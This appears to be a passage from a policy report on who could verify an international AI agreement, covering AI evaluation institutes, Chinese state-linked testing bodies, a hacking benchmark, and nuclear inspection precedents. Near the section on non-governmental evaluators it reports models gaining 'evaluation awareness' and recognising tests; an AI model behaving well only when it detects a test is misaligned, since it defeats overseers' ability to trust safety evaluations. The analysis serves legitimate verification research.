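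Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for sensitive material such as biological test questions and successful jailbreaks, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This is a reasonable rule for publication, but it would prevent an accused country from repeating the test in the most serious cases.

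In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They advise testers to grade every model's answers by the same criteria, but allow different prompts for different models when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. They also advise testers to record every change they make and its effect, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

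The record would help expose bias only if someone outside the testing team could read it. It is also hard to ensure that different teams test with equal effort. The UK institute has found that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent can use changes its measured ability and how fast the field appears to be progressing. Two teams could follow the guide correctly and still disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold because one had allowed the model more computing.

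The guide covers only existing automated tests. The members left out attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, and the interpretation of results. An agreement on dangerous AI would rely most on these parts of testing. Some may be covered later, since the members plan to turn to agents next.

### What the exercises show about multinational teams

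The exercises are good evidence that institutes from different countries can agree on a protocol, share the work and report where they differ. They also show that mixed teams have a practical advantage, because a reviewer who speaks Kiswahili may notice a dangerous answer that an English speaker would miss.

The joint tests provide almost no evidence that rivals would accept a multinational team's findings. The participants were mostly allies or partners, and none of the tests was meant to establish whether a government had broken a promise. France took part in testing a model from the French company Mistral, but a poor score would not have exposed France to sanctions or forced Mistral to withdraw the model. A multinational team would face a real test of its impartiality only when some of its members had to approve a damaging finding against their own government.

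### Whether the network could admit rivals

A Western group has admitted a former adversary before. The United States and six allies founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles, and Russia joined in 1995. The network could follow a similar path. Its change of focus from safety to measurement may have made this easier, because scientists can compare test methods without first agreeing on what AI should be allowed to say.

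Britain also has some experience of involving China in AI safety talks. It invited China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, where the Chinese government signed the same declaration as the United States. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to "other countries" without limiting the offer to allies. He wants the G20, which includes China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain takes over the presidency next year. One of its proposed principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

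The missile regime also supports the opposite case. China applied to join in 2004, and the members still have not admitted it, partly because of doubts about its export controls. Members of an AI testing body could likewise require China to prove itself trustworthy before it joins, even though the body was meant to help build that trust.

The network could become harder to join as its members work together. They based their first guide mainly on NIST's draft guidelines, so China would be joining a network whose common method was largely written by an American agency. Britain is adding separate agreements with Canada, Australia and Germany, and some of the most useful cooperation among allies involves secrets they would not share with Beijing. If China joined, the members might move that work into smaller groups. China could then attend the network's workshops but would have no access to the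 tests most likely to lead to an accusation against it.

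## China's state-linked AI testing bodies

China created a counterpart to the Western institutes partly because it did not want to be left out of their network. In 2024, while the Biden administration was preparing the network's first meeting, foreign specialists told China that it would need an AI safety institute even to be considered for an invitation, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*. Parts of the bureaucracy then competed to run one. The government settled on an association of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, after the network had already met without China.

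CnAISDA does not test models. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* noted that it describes its job as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with foreign institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found few signs that it would take on domestic work. Its leaders credibly claim the government's support, but it is not formally part of the government. Sheehan heard that it comes under the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. A foreign government that wanted Chinese test results would have to approach CnAISDA's members or the regulators.

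### Who tests AI in China

| Body | Answers to | What it tests for |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator | A Communist Party commission | Mainly political content; more recently also cyberattacks, psychological harm and AI agents |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Industry ministry | Harmful output, resistance to attack, invented answers and unsafe code |
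| National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | Industry ministry | Content, values, privacy, fairness and reliability (benchmark under construction) |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Backed by Shanghai's city government | Catastrophic risks |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Linked to Beijing's city government | Everyday harms and catastrophic risks |
| Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service | Central government and Party | Cyber vulnerabilities |

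CnAISDA's members include CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory, Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which also evaluates models. The Beijing institute is not on DigiChina's list of CnAISDA's members.

The CAC has the most power over developers. A 2023 regulation requires companies to assess generative AI services for safety, mainly to keep them from producing politically sensitive material. The CAC also runs a registration system, and TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, writes the detailed tests. The CAC's concerns have widened in the past two years. In 2025, TC260 and a cybersecurity centre published a list of AI risks that gave a lot of space to humans losing control of AI, and TC260 is now turning the list into technical standards.

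A Chinese developer may face a compulsory test on politics but none on biological weapons. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, has explained that China's rules for the most advanced AI do not require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

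CAICT's testing mixes the two concerns. In July 2025 it graded 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), rating two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", the safest grade. With the payments company Ant Group, it also found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of "content security risk". The US government would be unlikely to accept a verifier that marked a model down because its reasoning touched on sensitive subjects, and the Chinese government would similarly object to the US centre's score for Party narratives.

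For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models, planned the tests for June and July, and promised certificates and published results. It recruits companies through an industry alliance, so it has the same reason as the US centre to avoid embarrassing them. Most of its detailed results so far are anonymous. For example, it reported that harmful output from one unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% under attack.

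The industry ministry began another benchmark in July 2026. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that the ministry's research centre was recruiting companies and experts to help build it. The benchmark is to test models on six dimensions (content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness) and cover 31 specific risks in five categories. Hacking skill and weapons knowledge are not among the six dimensions, though they could be among the 31 risks.

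### A hacking test from Shanghai

The Shanghai laboratory's work is closest to that of the American and British institutes. Its first large report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025), covers tests of 18 Chinese and Western models for seven kinds of risk, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and self-replication. The laboratory placed results in green, yellow or red zones, where red means that a developer should stop work on the model or withdraw it. No model reached red, but the laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models in biology and chemistry. It ran some of its tests on Inspect, the British institute's free software, so Chinese and British testers already use at least some of the same tools.

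In February 2026 the laboratory published an update covering eight Chinese models and five American ones. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, gave ten of the models the same hacking software and set them 32 challenges in sealed environments:

- 17 challenges had one machine with one known flaw (20% of the score).
- Seven had several machines, in most cases with safe ones mixed in (30%).
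- Five required the model to break into one machine to reach the next (30%).
- Three put a firewall in front of the flaw (20%).

Each model got up to five attempts per challenge. The table gives the published scores, where 1 is perfect. The single-flaw column shows the published fractions as whole challenges, and the last column gives no credit for the firewall challenges.

| Model | Country | Single flaws exploited (of 17) | Overall score | Without firewall credit |
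|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 10 | 0.335 | 0.268 |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 7 | 0.280 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-max | China | 6 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | China | 6 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 7 | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 8 | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | China | 6 | 0.153 | 0.086 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | China | 5 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Kimi K2 | China | 4 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
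| Grok 4 | US | 1 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

The last column is needed because the report is inconsistent. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but they gave Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax credit for one success in three. They also call Seed-OSS the weakest model, though two others scored lower. These mistakes matter little, since the ten models rank in the same order with or without the firewall credit. Outsiders can check this because the laboratory published the weight and score for each part.

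It is unclear whether these results suit China. A Chinese laboratory might want to show that American models are the most dangerous at hacking, or might be reluctant to admit that they are the most capable. The US centre's findings about strong Chinese models are ambiguous in the same way. The Shanghai team also probably had to use the public versions of closed American models, so refusals may have lowered some of those models' scores.

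The Beijing institute published a clearer finding against its own interest in the same month. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models for 94 kinds of risk, with and without five jailbreaking methods. They found Anthropic's Claude models the safest overall, with the DeepSeek and GPT models level or close behind. They also reported that a version of DeepSeek V3.2 tuned for long reasoning was less safe than the ordinary version. Nobody faced a penalty as a result, but the paper is still good evidence that state-linked Chinese researchers can publicly rank an American company's models first.

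### Party and state control

Many Western officials would object to these bodies whatever scores they produced. In the foreword to their November report, the chairmen behind the House Homeland Security Committee's joint investigation compared Chinese AI to Huawei's network equipment and warned about technology developed "under the authority of the Chinese Communist Party".

None of the bodies in the table is independent, because the Party controls their superiors. The CAC doubles as the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, President Xi Jinping's chief of staff. In the ministries, Sheehan explains, the Party holds real power through reporting lines or internal committees. University presidents are generally Party officials too, according to Singer and colleagues.

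The US centre isn't independent either. The White House removed one of the centre's directors after four days and had it pause its public reports. The British institute belongs to the department that supports the prime minister. China's industry ministry both promotes the use of AI and oversees two of the testing bodies, a dual mandate much like the US centre's.

The United States and China differ more in what happens after a government interferes. The pause in Washington became known because officials talked to The Wall Street Journal, and a senator from the president's own party then objected publicly. If China's industry ministry told CAICT to suppress a result, a foreign government would probably never hear about it. American openness makes political pressure easier to detect, but Beijing would care more that it did not prevent the pause.

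Military links are a related worry. One CnAISDA member, an industrial research centre under the industry ministry, has a division that offers testing services to the defence industry. The US centre has very similar links through the taskforce it chairs, whose members include the defence department and the NSA.

### The National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work, and to keep what they know of it secret. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request this help. A Chinese tester that held an American model could therefore face a legal demand to hand it over, and could not tell the Americans.

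Chinese officials reject this reading. They point to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. Premier Li Keqiang also said in 2019 that China would not ask its companies to spy on other countries, but foreign governments have no way to check that assurance.

Western governments can also compel companies to help with surveillance. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, gave the government power to make communications companies help spy on foreigners abroad. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers issue secret orders to such companies. In early 2025 the press reported that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access to its customers' encrypted backups.

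These powers are narrower than China's, because they apply to particular kinds of company and judges have some oversight. A Chinese laboratory has no comparably independent court to turn to, whereas Apple could take its case to a tribunal and Yahoo fought an earlier American order in court, though it lost.

But the legal difference between the two countries matters less for government AI evaluators than for private companies. Nobody needs to compel the US centre to work with intelligence agencies, because its mandate already includes this. The courts that protect Apple would do little to protect a Chinese developer whose model the centre was testing. China's law also raises a problem that US law does not, because it covers citizens as well as organisations and so could apply to Chinese nationals who worked for an international verifier.

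American officials also have a more recent reason to fear giving Chinese testers access. In September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai of extracting capabilities from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", the Associated Press (2026) reported. Beijing rejected the accusation, but officials who believe it would expect a Chinese inspector to collect more information than checking compliance requires.

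### American trade restrictions

The US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence two months later. The list names foreign organisations that the department considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. American suppliers need a licence to send them goods, software or technology covered by US export rules.

Published research is outside those rules, so American testers can read the academy's papers. They might need a licence to send the academy an unpublished hacking test. The Commerce Department would decide whether to grant it and also houses the US centre, so one part of the department could have to ask another for permission to cooperate.

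China also has a blacklist. In October 2025 its commerce ministry added TechInsights, a Canadian firm known for taking apart Huawei's chips, to its list of unreliable entities. The case is relevant to verification because the firm's business is examining other people's technology. But TechInsights is a private company, and China does not seem to have listed the US centre or the British institute.

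A listing is weak evidence about the quality of an institution's tests, because Commerce was judging the institution's links and purchases. The listing is also the easiest of these obstacles to overcome. Washington could license a specific exchange or choose an unlisted partner, such as the Beijing institute, without a change in Chinese law.

### Sparse disclosure

Chinese developers publish very little about safety. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 specific models (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of those had results available by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

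The count probably makes the record look somewhat worse than it is, because it starts in 2021, when few companies anywhere published such tests, and because large companies release many minor models. Some developers may also have tested their models privately. Still, nine results published by launch in almost six years is very few, and leading American companies now usually publish a safety report with each major model.

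Government testers in the two countries are more alike, since both limit what they disclose. CAICT withholds model names, the NSA uses a classified benchmark, and the US centre has published little about the weaknesses of American models. Chinese developers partly make up for unpublished test results by releasing weights, which let foreign testers produce the results themselves. Foreign testers can do this only after release, so their work cannot replace the nearly 99% of launch-day results that were missing.

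### Chinese warnings about American AI

Chinese state bodies have also published assessments of American AI products, but so far these look more like security alerts than the US centre's reports. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned about "relay services", intermediaries that give people in China access to American models whose makers do not offer them there. The warning concerned the intermediaries more than the models. The ministry was worried about data leaks and unauthorised transfers abroad, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026).

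A month later, a vulnerability database run by the industry ministry issued an alert about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The alert warned that a "built-in monitoring mechanism" in versions released between April and late June could send sensitive information to a remote server without the user's consent. It advised users to uninstall those versions or upgrade to one without the monitoring code (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*).

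The alert had a factual basis. Anthropic had confirmed the previous week that it had hidden location-tracking code in the tool to stop rivals from copying its models. It responded to the alert by saying that people in China were not supposed to be using the product. The two sides broadly agreed on what the code did but disagreed over whether to call it a backdoor or a defence against theft. A verifier could face the same kind of dispute even after an accurate inspection.

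State media drew a much broader conclusion. The Global Times editorial *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026) argued that real security was impossible without "independent and controllable capabilities" throughout the supply chain. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had similarly used the US centre's first DeepSeek report to argue against relying on foreign AI.

The US government does not seem to have responded officially to the alert or to the Shanghai and Beijing evaluations. The Chinese government has been similarly quiet about the US centre's individual reports. Both have so far left responses to companies and commentators, and there is no record of either government accepting or formally contesting any of the other's findings.

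### Who China thinks should verify an agreement

Chinese officials have been clearer about who should govern AI than about who should inspect it. Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026) reports that Li Song, China's envoy to the UN in Vienna, said in April that China preferred the UN as the main channel for AI governance. The foreign ministry repeated this position in September. On military AI, Fudan University published an account of a Chinese official calling for the UN to play "an appropriate role". None of these statements is a proposal for UN inspectors.

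In July, Xi called for "a consensus-based global governance framework" and for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American institute that wants international limits on AI, so it has a reason to collect encouraging quotations. Xi does not appear to have named a body to do the monitoring. If "consensus" means that every government must agree, China could veto the choice of body.

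China's position on nuclear weapons suggests how it might bargain over AI. In a submission to the UN on verifying nuclear disarmament, China argued that discussing verification cannot replace disarmament, and that the countries with the largest arsenals bear "special and primary responsibility". Applied to AI, this would mean that the United States, as the leader, should accept limits first. China took part in two UN expert groups on nuclear disarmament verification, so it does not reject verification in principle.

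China has also proposed an institution of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam met in July 2026 in connection with signing the agreement to establish it, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The organisation has no known role in verification, and Washington would probably doubt its neutrality about as much as Beijing doubts that of the network of Western institutes.

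Chinese scientists have gone further than officials in supporting international verification. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring Chinese and Western experts together. In a statement from their 2024 meeting in Venice, participants called for internationally funded research into how states could verify one another's safety claims. Chinese and American researchers have since written a joint paper on verification. Yao and his colleagues have good access to China's leaders but do not speak for them.

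### What Washington might accept

Most American specialists want to start with something less than verification. Sheehan (2026) proposes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that the two countries share ways of testing for dangerous abilities while each regulates its own companies. He argues that this does not require trust. If Chinese officials claim to take a risk seriously, a technical conversation will often show whether they have really thought about it, though it cannot prove they will act.

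James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said in October that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI, citing a lack of data and different views of the risks, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He preferred to begin with standards and guidelines.

Even this would require a suitable Chinese partner. Sheehan considers the CAC the best counterpart for talks on compulsory testing because it has real authority. But it is used to policing content at home and has little experience discussing technical matters with foreign officials. CnAISDA's scholars have that experience but little formal power. A delegation would probably need people from both, along with approval from the top of the Party.

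### Non-governmental evaluators

An organisation outside the government might pass messages and methods between the two sides. The most established Chinese candidate is Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that calls itself an "independent social enterprise". It worked with the Shanghai laboratory to write the framework behind the laboratory's tests, and one of its staff helped write the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned.

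Concordia also works with developers. In November 2026, it and Z.ai published a plan for managing the risks of open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists eight contributors, three of whom work for Z.ai. This collaboration gives Concordia practical knowledge that an outsider would lack, but would make judging Z.ai afterwards awkward. Concordia is also a Chinese organisation subject to the National Intelligence Law. It could credibly help to design a test or explain a Chinese result abroad, but would be a poor choice to hold an American company's model weights.

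University researchers can help by publishing flaws that anyone can check. A group at Peking University found that a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree could make DeepSeek's R1 reason endlessly. Because the model's weights are open, the group needed no one's permission to test it, and sceptics in the United States could try the same question.

A tester from a third country avoids some of the legal objections. Neo Research, a private laboratory in Singapore, has used a method developed by Anthropic to test models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu for "evaluation awareness", the ability to recognise that they are being tested. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost none to nearly the American level within months. For instance, the reasoning of DeepSeek's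 V4 Pro included a statement that the test scenario was probably fictional.

Neo Research has no authority from either government to demand an unreleased model, and as a small private laboratory it might struggle to protect one from either country's spies. Its finding is also a problem for every candidate verifier, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could mislead even an inspector both governments trust.

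## National military inspectors under the INF and New START treaties

The American, British and Chinese bodies that test AI all answer to governments with a stake in the results. So did the inspectors who checked compliance with the main nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. For most of the years between 1988 and 2020, each government sent its own officials to inspect the other's missiles under the same rules, rather than relying on a neutral organisation. This is the strongest evidence that rivals can accept openly partisan verifiers.

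### The INF Treaty and the On-Site Inspection Agency

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 of these missiles by 1991 while inspectors from the other country watched. The American inspectors worked for the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the Defense Department set up in January 1988. Its first director, General Roland Lajoie, had previously run the US military mission in East Germany, which spent much of its time observing Soviet forces. In 1985 a Soviet sentry shot and killed one of his officers there. The Soviet Union still admitted Lajoie's inspectors, and Soviet inspectors got the same access to American bases.

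Under the INF Treaty, each side could at first make 20 short-notice visits a year. It could also keep up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one of the other side's missile plants. The Americans monitored a plant at Votkinsk that had made the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25, which had a similar first stage. In March 1990, Soviet officials let missiles leave the plant without allowing the Americans to X-ray them, because the two sides had not agreed on how to use the scanner. They soon agreed on a procedure, and the inspections continued.

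The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the two governments had planned. By then the inspection agency had become part of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which later carried out the American inspections under New START.

### One New START inspection

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The warheads were the hardest to check, because one missile can carry several and satellite images cannot show how many are inside. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* sets out much of the procedure for counting them.

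Each country first sent the other a list of proposed inspectors, and the other could refuse individual names. It could also have an approved inspector removed for breaking the inspection rules or facing criminal charges in its territory. The inspecting country gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, but did not say which base the team would visit. Up to ten inspectors then flew in, wearing civilian clothes, and their leader named the base within four hours of landing.

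The host had one hour to restrict activity at the base. After that, staff could not remove a missile or any container big enough to hide one, and could not start adding or removing warheads. The host had to bring the inspectors to the base within 24 hours of their team leader choosing it. The host's escorts controlled the inspectors' movements throughout.

At the base, the host declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile there, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the inspectors had to be able to count them.

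The inspectors brought tape measures, compasses, pocket calculators, torches and tamper-proof seals, and the host could impound anything it thought had a use other than inspection. They had no camera of their own, so if something puzzled them, an escort photographed it with the host's camera and both sides signed the print. The host also supplied the satellite receivers used to confirm that the team was at the right silo, and the two sides tested the receivers together beforehand.

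If the host said that an object on a missile was not a warhead, it could demonstrate this with a neutron detector, because nuclear warheads emit neutrons. The escort averaged two readings of the background radiation to get a number b. An object that the escort had moved away from the missile passed if its average reading was no higher than b + 4√b. With a background of 100 counts, the limit was 140. Random variation in the counts would push an ordinary object over the limit in well under one test in a thousand. The annex treats an object that passed the test as non-nuclear. If the object failed, the inspectors only recorded that its reading was above the limit.

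The two sides then signed a joint report. The escorts could use it to record a complaint that an inspector had broken the rules, and the team leader could add a reply. The inspectors could record complaints about the escorts in the same way. DTRA described these reports in slides as "factual accounts of what occurred on-site". The inspectors and their hosts did not have to agree on whether the inspected country was complying with the treaty. The two governments took unresolved questions to a joint commission, which had no outside judge.

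### The record from 2011 to 2026

Each country could make 18 inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Ten were for bases with deployed weapons and eight were for sites with only non-deployed ones. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation put the number of Russian sites at 35, so American inspectors could visit about half of them in a year.

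The United States and Russia each used their full quota of 18 inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By February 2023 they had made 328 inspections in total, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (American Society of International Law, 2023). All of these took place before the pandemic stopped inspections in March 2020. The two quotas add up to 324 inspections over nine years, so both countries seem to have used almost every inspection they were allowed. They continued inspections after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and after the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty that same year.

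The United States and Russia paused inspections by mutual agreement in March 2020 and never resumed them. In August 2022 the United States announced that it wanted to inspect a Russian site, and Russia responded by exempting all its facilities from inspection. Russia argued that American visa and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from reaching the United States. Washington denied this. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, amid the war in Ukraine, though Russia promised to respect the treaty's limits. The United States then withheld its own data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after Washington had not answered a Russian proposal to observe the limits for another year.

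The suspension also showed how much the inspections had contributed. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The U.S. State Department stated with "high confidence" in its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024, but it could not rule out that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. American intelligence could therefore detect a large violation without inspectors but not a small one. The department acknowledged that even inspections and declarations would not have removed all the uncertainty.

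### What took the place of neutrality

Reciprocal inspection worked without neutral inspectors because each government relied on its own. When American officers counted the warheads on a Russian missile, the count was mainly for the American government, which trusted them. Moscow only had to allow the visit and did not have to believe the American count, because it already knew how many warheads the missile carried.

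Equal access made the visits easier to tolerate. In 2012 Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, said that when Russia announced an inspection, the United States would announce one about a day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Each side knew that if it obstructed the other's inspectors, its own would probably be obstructed too. But a system based on equality is also easy to leave, because either side can claim that it no longer has equal access. Russia made that claim in 2022. The following year, US National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan defended withholding American data as a way to uphold reciprocity.

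The inspectors also had very little to interpret. Even a hostile officer would find it hard to report four covered warheads instead of three while the host's escorts watched. The two governments chose rules that kept the inspectors' task this simple. They counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20, because both countries normally kept bomber weapons in storage and inspectors would have found none on the aircraft to count. They did not limit warheads in storage.

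Counting missiles could not settle the dispute that ended the INF Treaty. The United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a cruise missile with a banned range, which Russia denied. In January 2019, Russia showed foreign military officials what it said were the missile's container and launcher. American officials did not attend, arguing that nobody could tell a missile's range by looking at it on display. The United States left the treaty that August. Its case rested largely on secret intelligence, so other countries had to decide whether to believe the accusation without seeing all the evidence.

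Each country also checked the other with satellites, and New START banned both from interfering with them or hiding weapons from them. This ban was especially important because inspectors could visit only sites the host had declared, so American satellites would have had to find any secret Russian missile base. START I, an earlier treaty, had named three suspect sites in each country for inspection, but New START dropped this list, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

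Even a few inspections could deter cheating. Suppose a country lied about the number of warheads on 5% of its missiles, and inspectors checked ten missiles at random in a year. They would have a 40% chance of catching at least one lie, and an 89% chance if the country lied about 20% of its missiles. A country that wanted a real military advantage would have to lie about many missiles and would probably get caught.

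Under New START, either government could respond to a violation by withdrawing on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. The treaty therefore needed no neutral judge, but the threat of withdrawal could deter violations only while both countries wanted to keep the treaty. By 2023 Russia apparently cared more about its conflict with the West over Ukraine than about the right to inspect American missiles.

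### Whether the same approach would work for AI

An AI model's test results are much harder to interpret than a warhead count. Even the allied British and American institutes assessed one model's hacking skill differently. The parties to New START could write a formula for the neutron test because physicists know how background radiation varies. Nobody has a similar formula for deciding when a model's help to a weapon-maker is "substantial".

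The United States and China could instead agree to inspect things that are easy to count, such as the chips in a declared data centre. This would be closer to New START and would rely less on the inspectors' judgement. But it could have the same weakness as the rule on bombers. Even an accurate count of chips could miss the danger, because developers can train a more capable model on the same chips by improving their methods.

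AI inspectors could also learn far more from a model than arms inspectors learned from a missile. An officer who inspected covered warheads learned how many there were, and escorts could stop him from learning much else. An AI inspector could leave with working jailbreaks or even a copy of the weights. The New START rules on cameras and equipment would reduce the risk of theft, but inspectors would still remember what they had learned.

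The other checks would be weaker too. Satellites can spot a large data centre and may help estimate its power use, but they cannot show which model is running inside. Allowing one hour to freeze a missile base was reasonable because missiles are large and hard to move, but a company could delete a model or send it to another country in that time.

The two countries would also benefit differently from equal rights of access. If each could inspect the other's models, China would probably learn more about released models than the United States would, because American testers can already download many of the Chinese ones. The United States might gain more from seeing China's unreleased models, but American officials already worry that China copies American companies' technology.

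Unequal arsenals do not always prevent a deal. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles under the INF Treaty as the United States did, but both countries accepted the same inspection rules. China, however, has so far avoided nuclear limits partly because its arsenal is smaller. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press article *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

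At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, China, Russia and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limits. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that President Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. This may signal flexibility, though one omission is weak evidence. China has some experience of reciprocal inspection. In 1997 it agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to limit forces near their shared borders and to inspect one another.

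Countries outside an AI agreement between the United States and China would have no inspectors of their own, but they could still learn something from either side's lack of complaints about the other. If American inspectors visited Chinese laboratories for years and Washington never complained, other governments would have good reason to think that China was complying, because the inspectors would work for a hostile government.

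That inference fails if the two rivals have a reason to stay quiet. Washington might overlook a Chinese violation because the United States was breaking the same rule. A country in Africa or South America could suffer from a pandemic that someone created with an American or Chinese AI model, but it would have no right to see the inspection reports. It would need a place in a multinational inspectorate, or at least access to the evidence.

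## Spying through the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq

A multinational inspectorate lets countries outside a rivalry share in the findings, and it looks less partisan than two rivals' officers inspecting each other. One such inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), worked in Iraq from 1991 to 1998. It found and destroyed most of Iraq's banned weapons, but US intelligence also used it to eavesdrop on the forces that protected President Saddam Hussein.

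### UNSCOM's task and its dependence on governments

Security Council Resolution 687 set the terms of the ceasefire after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had to declare its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with ranges over 150 kilometres, and let international inspectors supervise their destruction. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible for these weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq could not freely export oil until it complied.

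Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, expected a quick technical job because the embargo was costing Iraq about $30 million a day. In the Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), he described how Iraqi obstruction proved him wrong. At a chemical weapons plant, his team found the ashes of documents that the Iraqis had just burned. In June 1991, guards kept inspectors out of a suspected nuclear site, so two of them climbed a water tower and saw trucks leaving at the back. The inspectors chased the convoy until armed Iraqis shot at them.

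Satellite images had guided the inspectors to that site. UNSCOM needed such help because it was looking for things Iraq had not declared, which the IAEA's inspectors had missed before the war. UNSCOM also leased a U-2 reconnaissance plane from the United States, with an American pilot formally under UN command. Iraq was told when and where the plane would enter and leave its airspace, but not what it would photograph. German and later Chilean helicopter crews looked more closely at suspicious places. Ekéus estimated that about 90% of these turned out to be innocent.

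Most of UNSCOM's staff were on loan from governments, which also paid them, according to the UN Security Council's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000). Ekéus made each expert sign a contract to report only to him and take no instructions from home. A government that wanted information had to ask him, and he sometimes gave it an inspection report with sensitive details removed. He thought most experts kept their promise. But they depended on their governments for their salaries and probably for their next jobs, and he had little way to check what they said in private.

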